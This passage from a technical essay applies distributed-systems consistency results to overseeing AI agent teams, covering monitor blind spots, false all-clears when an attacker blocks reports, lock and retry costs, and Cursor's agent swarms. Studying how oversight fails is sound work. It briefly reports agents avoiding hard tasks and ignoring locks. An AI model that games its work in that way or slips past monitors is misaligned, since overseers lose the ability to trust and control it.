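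Many companies don't use these protections. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation, so it permits write skew even though its reads are linearizable. The paper also reports that few Aurora customers choose the serializable setting for their live applications. As one remedy, it suggests designing the data so that conflicting actions change the same item. The company could keep a count of running monitors, which every switch-off command must lower but never below one. Two overlapping commands would then conflict over the count, and the database would reject one of them.

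### What peer oversight assumes

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) propose having agents oversee one another. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm no matter what the others did. A decision process has *k-oversight* if, for every possible harm, at least $k$ agents are responsible. They prove that if reassigning decisions among agents can achieve $k$-oversight at all, $k$ agents are enough, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such an assignment. They describe two-oversight as a defence against a single rogue agent.

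If each overseer controls one monitor, the company has two-oversight, since either overseer could have prevented the harm by never switching off their own monitor. That strategy would rule out maintenance, though. A more practical one is to switch off a monitor only while the other is running, which requires knowing the current state. The proposal assumes that knowledge. Agents act one at a time, and a strategy assigns an action to each exact state of the process, so every agent knows the current state when its turn comes, and the model doesn't include outdated or partial views.

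In one of Mohsen and Naumov's examples, three factories each dump one load of waste into a lake, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The first factory can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. One company controls the first factory and acts first. Another company, Purple, controls the other two. Purple can always save the fish by using B and C if the first load went into A, or C and A if it went into B, so the process has one-oversight. But if Purple's copy of the records doesn't yet include the first load, none of its four possible plans is safe in both cases, and the definition would still count Purple as responsible.

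In a second example, two agents control three factories each, and it takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. Either agent can prevent harm by sending one load to each lake, without knowing what the other has done, so two-oversight holds regardless of replication lag. Before relying on peer oversight, a designer should check whether each agent's preventive strategy depends on what the others have just done.

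### Monitors with a shared blind spot

If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful events, independently of one another, all three miss the same event only 0.1% of the time. But if all three read one copy that lacks the event 10% of the time, they all miss it at least 10% of the time. Let $q$ be the chance that the copy lacks the event, $m$ the chance that a monitor overlooks an event that the copy does contain, and $n$ the number of monitors. The chance that all of them miss it is

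$$q + (1-q)\,m^n .$$

With $q$ and $m$ both at 10%, a single monitor misses 19% of events, three miss 10.1%, and a hundred still miss 10%. It would help much more to have one of the three read the primary, which lowers the figure to

$$\big(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2\big) \times 0.1 \approx 1.1\% .$$

This still assumes that the monitors make their own mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all run on the same language model.

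An overseer may not notice the shared blind spot, because three monitors that report "no violation" seem to confirm one another. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent false all-clear" for the dangerous case, where a monitor reports no violation and treats its evidence as complete even though a violation has occurred.

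They prove that more work by the monitor can't always prevent this. As with revocation records that end at the receiver, two different runs can leave the same evidence. In one run, D ordered nothing; in the other, D's and C's orders together broke a rule, and an attacker blocked the report of D's order. A monitor that must answer by a deadline therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown".

The monitor can reserve "unknown" for cases where evidence may be missing. Each agent numbers its events consecutively, so if the monitor has event 7 but not event 6, event 6 must exist. A missing final event leaves no gap in the numbering, so each agent also sends a regular signal, like the one in the Agent Status Protocol but with the highest event number the agent has used. This requires one message per agent per period, regardless of the number of events.

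Kekatos and colleagues tested the method on a robot swarm whose plans came from a language model, and deliberately introduced faults. Their system gave no silent false all-clears, while a coordinator that used whatever evidence arrived gave three. The method assumes that agents number their own events honestly. For the purchasing team, the software that carries out the tool calls could number the events instead.

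### How many verdicts monitors need

A system with several monitors may need more than three verdicts. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, question the common assumption that each monitor gives one of two verdicts and that any alarm can trigger a repair. When monitors can fail and communicate unreliably, their views inevitably differ. *A lower bound on the number of opinions needed* (2020) notes that monitors limited to "true" and "false" can check only a few rules under these conditions.

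Suppose every large order in the ledger needs an approval, and two monitors reading different standbys each report whether the records they have received satisfy this rule. In one run, an order has its approval. The first monitor has received only the order and reports "false", while the second has received the order and its approval and reports "true". In another run, an order has no approval. The first monitor has received the order and reports "false", while the second has received nothing and reports "true". The overseer gets one "true" and one "false" in both runs, although only the second run broke the rule. If the second monitor could report "order approved" or "no order yet" instead of just "true", the overseer could tell the two runs apart.

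Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, give a number of verdicts that is always enough. It depends on the rule's alternation number $k$, which is roughly how often the rule can switch between looking satisfied and looking broken as a run continues. Monitors can handle the rule consistently with

$$2\lceil k/2 \rceil + 4$$

verdicts, which is four when $k$ is 0 and six when $k$ is 1 or 2. Unlike the "possibly" and "definitely" verdicts of a single monitor, these let an overseer interpret answers from monitors that disagree. A dashboard that reduces each monitor to a red or green light throws that information away.

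### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Detailed reports describe two large failures in which programs or control rooms acted on conflicting views of a system's state. Neither involved AI agents, so they are only parallels from other automated systems.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon Web Services (AWS) products depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains that a program called the Planner regularly produces plans for which addresses to list. Three independent workers, called Enactors, apply the plans. The outage began with an unlucky sequence:

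1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same moment, the first Enactor wrote its old plan over the newer one for DynamoDB's main entry in the region.
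5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address in that entry.

This happened at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their cached copies of the old records expired.

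The first Enactor applied its plan as if it were still the newest, and the second deleted that plan as if it were not in use. A fresher reading at the start would not have helped, because the first Enactor's check was correct at the time. Each write was a transaction, but the check took place outside it. Repeating the check inside each write would have blocked step 4. Checking that a plan was not in use as part of the operation that deleted it would have blocked step 5. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the fault before turning them on again.

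Better agreement between the Enactors would have prevented the outage but not sped up the recovery. The disruption lasted until 2:20 PM, almost 12 hours after the DNS records were corrected. Engineers spent much of that time dealing with a backlog in the system that manages AWS's physical servers, and they had no established procedure for recovering from it.

Another automated overseer then checked the health of new servers before their network settings had fully reached them, so some healthy servers failed the check and lost their traffic. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic response to these failures, which brought the healthy servers back into service. AWS's customer support site had a related problem. It could bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users for almost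 three hours.

### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructed what the operators in each control room knew. FirstEnergy operated the lines where the trouble began, and MISO was its reliability coordinator. PJM had the same role for AEP, a neighbouring utility. Times are Eastern Daylight Time.

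| Time | Event | What the control rooms believed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Its operators don't notice and take the silence as normal |
| 14:32 | AEP reports that a line they share, Star–South Canton, failed briefly at 14:27 | FirstEnergy has no alarm for it and doesn't pursue the report |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | FirstEnergy gets no alarm, and MISO's main monitoring tool still counts the line as working |
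| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from the site | FirstEnergy sees no problem, and AEP decides to treat its own evidence as a "fluke" |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | Four minutes later, MISO calls FirstEnergy about what would happen if that line failed |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
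| 15:48 | PJM and MISO compare readings for another line, Sammis–Star | The readings differ, and they wonder if Star–South Canton is back in service |
| 15:56 | PJM warns FirstEnergy that Sammis–Star is overloaded | FirstEnergy can't confirm it and thinks the trouble is at AEP |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star fails | The blackout starts to spread |

FirstEnergy's sensors worked throughout, and its computers kept collecting valid data and sending it to AEP and MISO, so the neighbours could see failures that FirstEnergy's own operators missed. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when two servers failed, at 14:41 and 14:54. They restarted one and believed they had fixed the problem, but didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked.

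The absence of alarms falsely indicated that all was well. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, but regular "still working" messages might have revealed the failure when they stopped. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American grid-reliability organization, adds that if FirstEnergy had known about the failure, it could have asked its neighbours and MISO to watch its lines more closely.

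AEP's first call, at 14:32, could have revealed the alarm failure if the two companies had compared logs, because FirstEnergy's was missing an event. A fresh reading of the line would not have revealed it, because Star–South Canton was back in service by then and the companies disagreed only about what had happened at 14:27. If the missing event had made FirstEnergy's operators suspect their alarms, they would have known about the problem 70 minutes before the 15:42 call.

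The control rooms also sometimes agreed by accepting the wrong view. AEP set aside correct evidence after FirstEnergy contradicted it. At MISO, an engineer suspected that a line in southern Ohio had failed, but an operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make MISO's grid model work with the line in service before the operator called PJM and learned that it was out. Within FirstEnergy, operators rarely shared the warnings they received and kept separate handwritten logs instead of a common electronic one.

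If the operators had shared a correct picture of the grid soon after 15:05, FirstEnergy would have had up to an hour to act. The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have averted the blackout, but they also say that 15:46 may already have been too late. Knowing the state of the lines would not have been enough by itself, because FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. AEP and PJM did recognize an overload at 15:35, but the 350-megawatt reduction in power transfers they began to arrange would have made little difference. Better agreement would not have kept the first three lines in service either, because they failed when they touched overgrown trees, at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings.

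## What stronger guarantees cost

The purchasing company could prevent many of the errors described so far by making its ledger linearizable and its agents' work serializable. Linearizability makes readers and writers wait for messages between copies of the ledger, and when those messages stop, some users get no answer. Serializability makes agents wait for one another or repeat their work, which can add minutes when the work is language model inference.

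### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can offer consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved this after giving each term an exact meaning:

- Consistency means linearizability.
- Availability means that every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response.
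- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps both properties even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof needs only two copies of the ledger. Suppose people can read and write either copy, and both show $4,000 when the connection between them fails.

1. B orders cables for $800 at one copy. By availability the order must complete, although this copy can't reach the other.
2. The overseer then reads the balance at the other copy. By availability that copy must answer.
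3. No message has reached the overseer's copy, so it is in exactly the position it would be in if B had ordered nothing. It would then have to answer $4,000, so it answers $4,000 now.
4. B's order was complete before the overseer's read began, so a linearizable ledger would have returned $3,200.

The argument holds for any number of copies that a failure splits into two groups. An overseer who insists on a current balance must therefore accept sometimes seeing no balance.

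Gilbert and Lynch proved that the conflict remains even if every machine has a timer and the maximum message delay is known. But timers let a machine distinguish a lost message from a slow one. It can request the balance from a central copy, wait long enough for a reply, and use the last value it received if none arrives. Readers then get current data whenever messages arrive in time, and the screen could label the fallback value as old. Once the network has lost no messages for longer than a set time $t$, new reads reflect every write from before that period.

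In this design, a machine also acknowledges a write when it gets no response from the central copy, then keeps trying to deliver it. That would be dangerous for an overseer, because an order to stop B would appear to have succeeded before it had reached the central copy. An oversight tool should report such an order as undelivered.

Availability in the CAP theorem differs from uptime. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (Kleppmann, 2015) points out that the definition has no time limit, so a service that takes a week to respond counts as available. If every network failure eventually ends, a linearizable store can wait for the repair before answering and still count as available, so the theorem strictly requires failures that never end. Conversely, a store with a single primary can have excellent uptime and still be "unavailable", because a user who can't reach the primary can't write. The purchasing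 ledger is neither available in the theorem's sense nor linearizable. An overseer cut off from the primary can't approve anything, and the standby's balance is 5 seconds old even in normal operation.

Kleppmann prefers to treat a network failure as a long delay and ask what share of requests get an answer within some limit. That share depends heavily on the number of copies. Some linearizable stores need replies from only a majority of the copies. If there are two copies, a majority is both of them, so any break between them stops the service. A store with three copies can still serve everyone who can reach two of them.

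### Waiting when the network works

CAP concerns failures, but stronger guarantees can also add latency when the network is working normally. In *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design*, Abadi (2012) combined the two tradeoffs under the name PACELC. If there is a partition (P), a system chooses between availability (A) and consistency (C); else (E), it chooses between latency (L) and consistency (C). Abadi argued that the latency-consistency tradeoff had influenced several well-known databases more directly than CAP had.

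Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, calculated how long the wait must be. Suppose that messages take at most $d$ and at least $d-u$, so that $u$ is the uncertainty in the delay, and ignore the time for local computing. If the machines' clocks are only roughly synchronized, the worst-case times in any linearizable store satisfy

$$t_{\text{read}} \ge \frac{u}{4}, \qquad t_{\text{write}} \ge \frac{u}{2} .$$

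Even with perfect clocks, and even for sequential consistency,

$$t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{write}} \ge d .$$

Suppose agents C and D each record a plan to order monitors and then check whether the other has recorded one. If recording and checking together take less than $d$, both agents can finish before either one's message arrives. Neither finds the other's plan, so the company gets two sets of monitors. This couldn't happen if the four operations took place in a single order, because the last one would be a check made after both plans were recorded, and it would find the other agent's plan.

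If messages between the company's offices take 40 to 90 milliseconds, a linearizable read takes at least 12.5 milliseconds in the worst case, a write at least 25, and the two together at least 90. Ninety milliseconds is 2.4% of an agent's 3.75-second step and 0.2% of the overseer's 45 seconds. That delay might matter for a busy website, but it would hardly slow a team of language models. The overseer's gain is also modest, since a linearizable ledger with a direct display raised the chance of a correct balance only from 54% to 63%.

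The same waits become serious when the network slows down. Kleppmann classifies the guarantees by whether an operation takes longer as network delay increases. The last column shows what this means for an overseer who loses contact with the other copies for ten minutes.

| Guarantee | Writes | Reads | The overseer who is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Wait for the network | Wait for the network | Waits up to ten minutes for a balance |
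| Sequential consistency, set up for fast reads | Wait for the network | Immediate | Sees an old balance at once but can't complete an approval |
| Causal consistency | Immediate | Immediate | Sees an old balance at once, and approvals reach the agents later |

A sequentially consistent store can have fast writes if its reads are slow. Causal consistency with converging copies is the strongest guarantee that never makes a read or write wait for the network.

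### Locks and retries

Two-phase locking is one of two classic ways databases make work serializable. An agent takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it, and keeps its locks until it finishes. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock keeps all other agents out. If agents C and D both read the balance and then both try to change it, each waits for the other to release its shared lock, and the system has to break the deadlock by cancelling one agent's work.

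In optimistic validation, each agent works without locks and keeps its changes in a private buffer. When it finishes, the system checks whether any of the data the agent read has since changed. If none has, the system publishes the agent's changes. Otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again.

Both methods suit transactions that take milliseconds. Suppose the purchasing agents lock the balance for five minutes per task, and tasks arrive at random, averaging eight an hour. The lock is then held two-thirds of the time, and by the queue formula used earlier for approvals, a task waits an average of five minutes to begin. At ten tasks an hour, the average wait is 12.5 minutes. An overseer who asks for a current balance must also wait for the lock.

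For optimistic validation, suppose that a conflicting write arrives at random every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a task of $T$ minutes is

$$p = 1 - e^{-T/10} .$$

For a five-minute task this is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%. For a 5-millisecond database transaction it is about 1 in 120,000. If each attempt fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts is

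$$\frac{1}{1-p} = e^{T/10},$$

which grows exponentially with the length of the task. Stopping at the first conflict, instead of checking only at the end, saves some of the wasted time and reduces the expected total to $10\,(e^{T/10} - 1)$ minutes.

| Task | Chance of a conflict per attempt | Expected attempts | Total time, checking at the end | Total time, stopping at the first conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
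| 5 milliseconds | 0.0008% | 1.00 | 5 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 1.65 | 8.2 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 20 | 10 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 403 | 17 days | 2.8 days |

The formula assumes that the conflicting writes never stop. In a small team, the other agent often finishes and the next attempt succeeds. But Lyu and colleagues note that agents read very broadly, searching whole repositories or listing everything in a cluster. If an agent reads ten files that each change every 100 minutes, it faces a conflict every ten minutes.

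Neither optimistic validation nor locking fits systems outside the database. Optimistic validation holds an agent's changes in a private buffer until they are checked, but an agent debugging a live cluster has to apply a change to see its effect. Locking needs a way to undo the work of an agent that is aborted to break a deadlock, and the database can't recall an email that agent has sent to a supplier.

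### Measured costs

Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on their ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials of each pair on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They gave up on a trial if an agent had to restart five times in a row. The figures for CoAgent, their own system, come from a different method, which asks agents to repair their work.

| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | Tokens relative to one agent at a time | Interruptions per trial |
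|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Locking | 1.04 | Higher, with no average given | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic validation | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | None |

Two agents working in parallel can at best approach a 1.5x speedup here, because one task in each pair usually takes longer. Locking eliminated nearly all of that gain, because both agents typically read widely at the start and then deadlocked as soon as they tried to write. Optimistic validation was slower than running the tasks one after another.

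Khan measured much lower costs. In 900 sessions on GPT-4o, snapshot isolation, which also validates work at the end, added no cost that Khan could separate from ordinary variation. Locking was free in two of the three workloads. In the third, where three agents handled a support ticket, it cost 1.6 times as much as no protection on GPT-4o and 2.2 times as much on Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Khan gives 2.3 as the upper limit.)

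A smaller test by Khan, which matched sessions by their random seed, found that snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on the planner-and-executor workload. The test cancelled work at random, with a 5% chance at each commit, instead of relying on real conflicts, which are very rare in this workload. The 8% figure therefore depends on the cancellation rate Khan chose.

Khan's methods were also cheap because they sometimes dropped work without redoing it. When an editor and a reviewer shared a document, both locking and snapshot isolation discarded the review in every session. The model had already written it, so the bill hardly changed, but the document went unreviewed. Snapshot isolation also let stale generation through in 3% of the support-ticket sessions, because it validates only operations that write something. An overseer that reads the ledger and sends its verdict by chat would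 also escape validation.

Another of Khan's experiments helps explain much of the gap between the two papers. Up to 16 agents on GPT-4o mini competed for the same items, and the system made them redo cancelled work. Over 155 pairs of sessions, the extra tokens came to about 108% of the abort rate, so each cancellation led to roughly one more generation. Lyu and colleagues' 0.95 restarts per trial are about 0.48 per agent. Khan's results would imply 51% more tokens at that rate, and Lyu and colleagues measured 83%. The comparison is rough because the papers count cancellations differently, but most of the gap between 8% and 83% seems to come from how often agents conflict. Task length may account for the rest. In Khan's timed sessions on GPT-4o, the whole team finished in 5 to 9 seconds, while one of Lyu and colleagues' pairs took 50 seconds when run one after the other, so a late restart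 discarded more work.

The papers also disagree about locking partly because they emphasize different drawbacks. An agent uses no tokens while it waits for a lock. In Khan's contention experiment, locking changed the token count by about 1%, but Khan estimates that the elapsed time grew several-fold with 16 agents. A company that looks only at its bill from the model provider could miss this delay, which is the main drawback of locks.

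### Notify and repair

CoAgent relies on judging whether a conflict matters, which a database transaction can't do. Suppose A and B work under CoAgent at the same time.

1. Before they start, the system puts them in a fixed order, say B and then A. The result should match what they would have done one at a time in that order.
2. Each agent sees its own changes and those of agents ahead of it, but not those of agents behind it. If A has already changed something that B now reads, the system gives B a saved earlier copy or temporarily undoes A's change.
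3. Writes take effect at once. If B writes to an item after A has, and the order matters, the system undoes A's write, applies B's and then restores A's on top. Every tool that makes a reversible change must come with a way to undo it.
4. If B changes something that A has already read, A gets a notice with the new value before its next step. A decides whether its plan still holds and redoes only the parts that don't.

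Suppose A has read a balance of $4,000 and spent four minutes choosing laptops for $3,000 when B orders cables for $800. Optimistic validation would discard A's four minutes of work. Under CoAgent, A learns that the remaining $3,200 is enough and carries on. If B had spent $1,500, A would have to find cheaper laptops but could keep its research. In the canary case, the agent repaired its work 6.4 seconds after the conflicting write, compared with about 29 seconds for a restart.

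The agents have a fixed order, and each receives notices only from agents ahead of it. Suppose C must set the hardware budget to half the software budget, while D must set the software budget to half the hardware budget. If each received notices of the other's changes, both would keep halving forever. With C ahead of D, C halves once, D adjusts to the result, and they stop.

Agents can't take actions that nobody can undo, such as making payments or sending emails, until every agent ahead of them in a fixed order has finished. That would be a serious limitation for the purchasing team, where most tasks end in a payment. The agents could compare prices in parallel, but they would have to pay in order, and one slow agent at the front would delay all the other payments.

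The protocol's guarantee applies only once all the agents have stopped and dealt with their notices. An overseer who reads the live state before then may see a change that the system is about to undo, or approve a purchase that an agent is about to revise.

The method depends on agents judging notices correctly. In 5 of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice was relevant, and the result was wrong. If each conflict independently carries a 5% risk, a job with ten conflicts goes wrong about 40% of the time. Lyu and colleagues expect better models to misjudge notices less often. Including the new value in the notice may matter a lot, because plain alerts helped only somewhat in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

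Agents must also use tools that declare everything they read and change. Where only a command line was available, Lyu and colleagues had a separate agent write such tools as needed. That agent built 25 tools over 71 tasks and accounted for about a third of the model costs. Total cost was still 14% lower than with an unrestricted command line, because the ready-made tools helped the working agent finish in fewer steps.

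### Cursor's experience with large coding teams

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published the most detailed account of these problems in a large team of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. They held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without acquiring the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the equivalent at one to three agents.

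If each agent needs the lock for a share $f$ of its working time, the team can never do more than $1/f$ agents' worth of work. A ceiling of two or three agents' worth means that agents held the lock for a third to a half of their working time. Updating a small file takes milliseconds, so they were probably holding the lock while the model generated its output.

Cursor then tried an optimistic scheme, in which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor made more progress by having planners divide up the project and workers each complete one task in their own copy of the code.

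Central checking caused further delays. An "integrator" agent, which checked the quality of all work before accepting it, became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, and Cursor removed it. Requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be completely correct also halted the system over minor errors, as many agents rushed to fix the same one. Lin reports that the team now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a final clean-up before release.

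At its peak, this system made about 1,000 commits an hour. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each would take 13 people working without a break. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that by July 2026 a new version had reached about 1,000 commits a second, which would take 45,000 people to review at the same pace.

The new version runs on a version control system that Cursor built because Git's locks could not keep up. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, since workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. When both versions used Grok 4.5 to rebuild the SQLite database in a test, the old one had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Cursor had also changed the planning, review and handling of large files, so the drop can't be credited to the new version control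 alone. The old version made about 70 times as many commits as the new one in the first two hours, and Lin thinks most of them were busywork.

### Who bears the costs

Each method puts the burden on different people and programs. The table uses the purchasing team, with eight five-minute tasks an hour and a conflicting write every ten minutes. CoAgent's 15% figure comes from tests by Lyu and colleagues.

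| Method | Agents | Inference | Overseer | When the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizable ledger | Wait about a tenth of a second | No change | Gets the latest balance almost at once | Anyone who can't reach enough copies gets no balance |
| Lock for the whole task | Wait five minutes on average | Repeated after a deadlock | Waits for the lock to read a current balance | An agent that is cut off while holding the lock blocks everyone |
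| Optimistic validation | Don't wait, but may start again | 65% more if the check comes at the end | May review work that the system then discards | Cut-off agents can't finish their tasks |
| CoAgent | Wait before irreversible actions | About 15% more | May see changes that the system later undoes | Notices stop, so nobody can confirm that the work is final |

The company can put a time limit on locks so an agent that loses contact doesn't block the others forever. But that agent may still be working when its lock expires, and unless the ledger then rejects its writes, two agents can change the balance at once.

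Most of these drawbacks depend on how much time passes between reading and writing, so it helps to keep inference out of that interval. A could compare laptops without any protection and then have ordinary software check the balance and reserve the money in a single 5-millisecond transaction. A lock that short would delay almost nobody, and the transaction would fail only if too little money was left, whereas optimistic validation of the whole task fails after any change to the balance. The company would still have to decide which other facts to include in the check, because the transaction would not otherwise detect changes to the prices and delivery dates that A read four minutes earlier.

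## Oversight tasks that can do without coordination

Some oversight tasks need no coordination, so the overseer can do them without waiting to hear from other agents or replicas. Even a 5-millisecond transaction, by contrast, needs an answer from the primary, which may not come during a network failure. Whether a task needs coordination depends mainly on what the overseer wants to know.

### Answers that later records can't withdraw

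*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two jobs that involve data spread over several machines. The first is finding deadlocks. Each machine has records of some of the transactions that are waiting for others. If its records show two transactions waiting for each other, they are deadlocked, and no record from another machine will change that. The second is garbage collection, which means deleting objects in memory that nothing refers to any more. A machine that finds no reference to an object can't safely delete it until it has checked with all the other machines, because one of them may hold a reference.

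The two jobs differ in what new information can do to an answer. Let $P(S)$ be the set of answers that a program gives when it has received the set of records $S$. The program is monotonic if

$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; P(S) \subseteq P(T),$$

so that more records can add answers but never withdraw one. By the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it. "Consistent" here means that the final output doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. That is a looser requirement than linearizability, because a reader may see old values along the way.

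Suppose the purchasing company keeps its suppliers' bank details in a file, and the software that carries out each agent's tool calls logs every time the agent opens or closes the file. The overseer has received the logs of A and B but not those of C and D.

The overseer can answer "Has any agent opened this file?" with yes if A's log shows an opening, and nothing in the missing logs can change that answer. If neither log shows one, the overseer can only conclude "not as far as we know". "Is no agent using it now?" is harder to answer because agents close files as well as open them. The overseer needs current reports from all four agents, and they must then not use the file until the overseer has acted on the answer.

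To give an all-clear, the overseer also has to know that there are four agents. Ameloot and colleagues showed that monotonic programs are exactly those that can work without a list of the machines taking part. The overseer can therefore raise an alarm using reports from any of the agents, but it needs a complete list to give an all-clear, which can be wrong if the list omits a fifth agent.

Some alarms, like an all-clear, depend on something being absent. An alarm that an order has no approval may be wrong because the approval has not arrived yet. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a remedy from online shopping. A customer's checkout message lists every earlier change to the cart, and the server waits until it has all of them before processing the checkout. Likewise, each order in the ledger could carry the number of its approval. A monitor would wait for that entry before judging the order,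 and could raise a final alarm at once if the order listed no approval.

An all-clear can also be made final, but only by refusing further input. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) uses the example of an election with three voters. Once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, that candidate has won, whatever the third voter does. If the first two ballots are for different candidates, an official who wants to declare "no majority" as the final result has to close the polls and refuse the third ballot. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment and treats coordination as the means of enforcing it.

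The claim "No agent opened the file before 11:00" becomes final when every agent has confirmed that it has no more events to send from before 11:00. A watermark provides this confirmation. A monitor that waits 30 seconds and then gives the all-clear may be wrong, because agent D's log could still arrive and show an opening at 10:58. A narrower report, such as "no opening in A's log up to entry 40 or in B's up to entry 65", needs no coordination and stays true.

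### A spending limit with and without refunds

Suppose a team of agents may spend $10,000 a month, and the overseer adds up the purchase orders it has received so far, in any sequence and from any copy of the shared state. If they total $10,400, the team has broken the limit, since further orders can only raise the total. If they total $9,200, the overseer can't tell whether the team is within the limit, because some orders may not have arrived yet.

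Once refunds are possible, neither answer is final. Orders totaling $10,400 may arrive before news of a $900 refund, which brings the total down to $9,500.

| | "Over the limit" | "Within the limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Orders only | Final | Provisional |
| Orders and refunds | Provisional | Provisional |

The company could get a final alarm back by applying the limit to orders before refunds, but that is a different, stricter rule. It could also ask whether spending was *ever* over the limit. If a single primary numbers the entries and every standby receives them in that order, an overseer who sees the total reach $10,400 at entry 812 knows that spending went over the limit, even if entry 813 is a refund. The primary still has to coordinate once, when it decides the order of the entries, but readers need no further coordination. Hellerstein gives the same explanation for a common database design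 in which machines first agree on a log of commands and each copy then follows it.

Estimates of how much work is monotonic are rough. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) used a language model to classify 13,417 tasks from a database of American occupations as if several agents shared them, and the model labeled 42% monotonic. These tasks come from all kinds of jobs, so the share among oversight tasks could be quite different.

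*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) uses CALM to explain a travel-planning experiment by Ou and colleagues, in which agents shared a notebook they could add to but not edit. With the notebook and another agent to direct the discussion, the team solved 25% of the tasks, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook needed no locks because no agent ever withdrew an entry. That fits the theorem, but the experiment didn't include an editable notebook for comparison. Such a notebook also protects only the record, not the decisions agents base on it. If an agent books a hotel because it finds no booking in the notebook, an earlier booking may still appear there later.

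### Rules that still hold after merging

CALM applies to questions, but an overseer also wants the agents to keep to rules when they write to different copies. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, give a test for this called invariant confluence. Take two states, $D_1$ and $D_2$, that grew out of the same earlier state on separate copies, with the rule $I$ holding at every step. The agents' actions pass the test if merging any two such states gives a state that also obeys the rule:

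$$I(D_1) \wedge I(D_2) \;\Rightarrow\; I(D_1 \sqcup D_2),$$

where $\sqcup$ stands for merging. Bailis and colleagues proved that copies can enforce a rule without coordination, while answering every request and eventually agreeing, exactly when the actions pass.

The rule "every order must name a supplier on the company's list" can be enforced without coordination if agents only add orders and suppliers. Checking each new order against the local copy of the list is enough, because merging copies removes nothing and the order's supplier stays on the list. If agents can also delete suppliers, enforcing the rule requires coordination, because one agent may delete a supplier from its copy while another adds an order from that supplier to a different copy.

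The rule "at least one safety monitor must be on" can be broken when two overseers each switch off a different monitor on separate copies of the state. Each copy still has one monitor running, but the merged state has none. Bailis and colleagues give the same example with a database that must always have at least one user, where two people each delete a different user.

Keeping the balance above zero requires coordination for orders but not for refunds, which only raise it. With $4,000 left, one copy can accept a $3,000 order for laptops while another accepts a $1,500 order for desks. Each copy's balance stays above zero, but when the copies merge, the balance is −$500.

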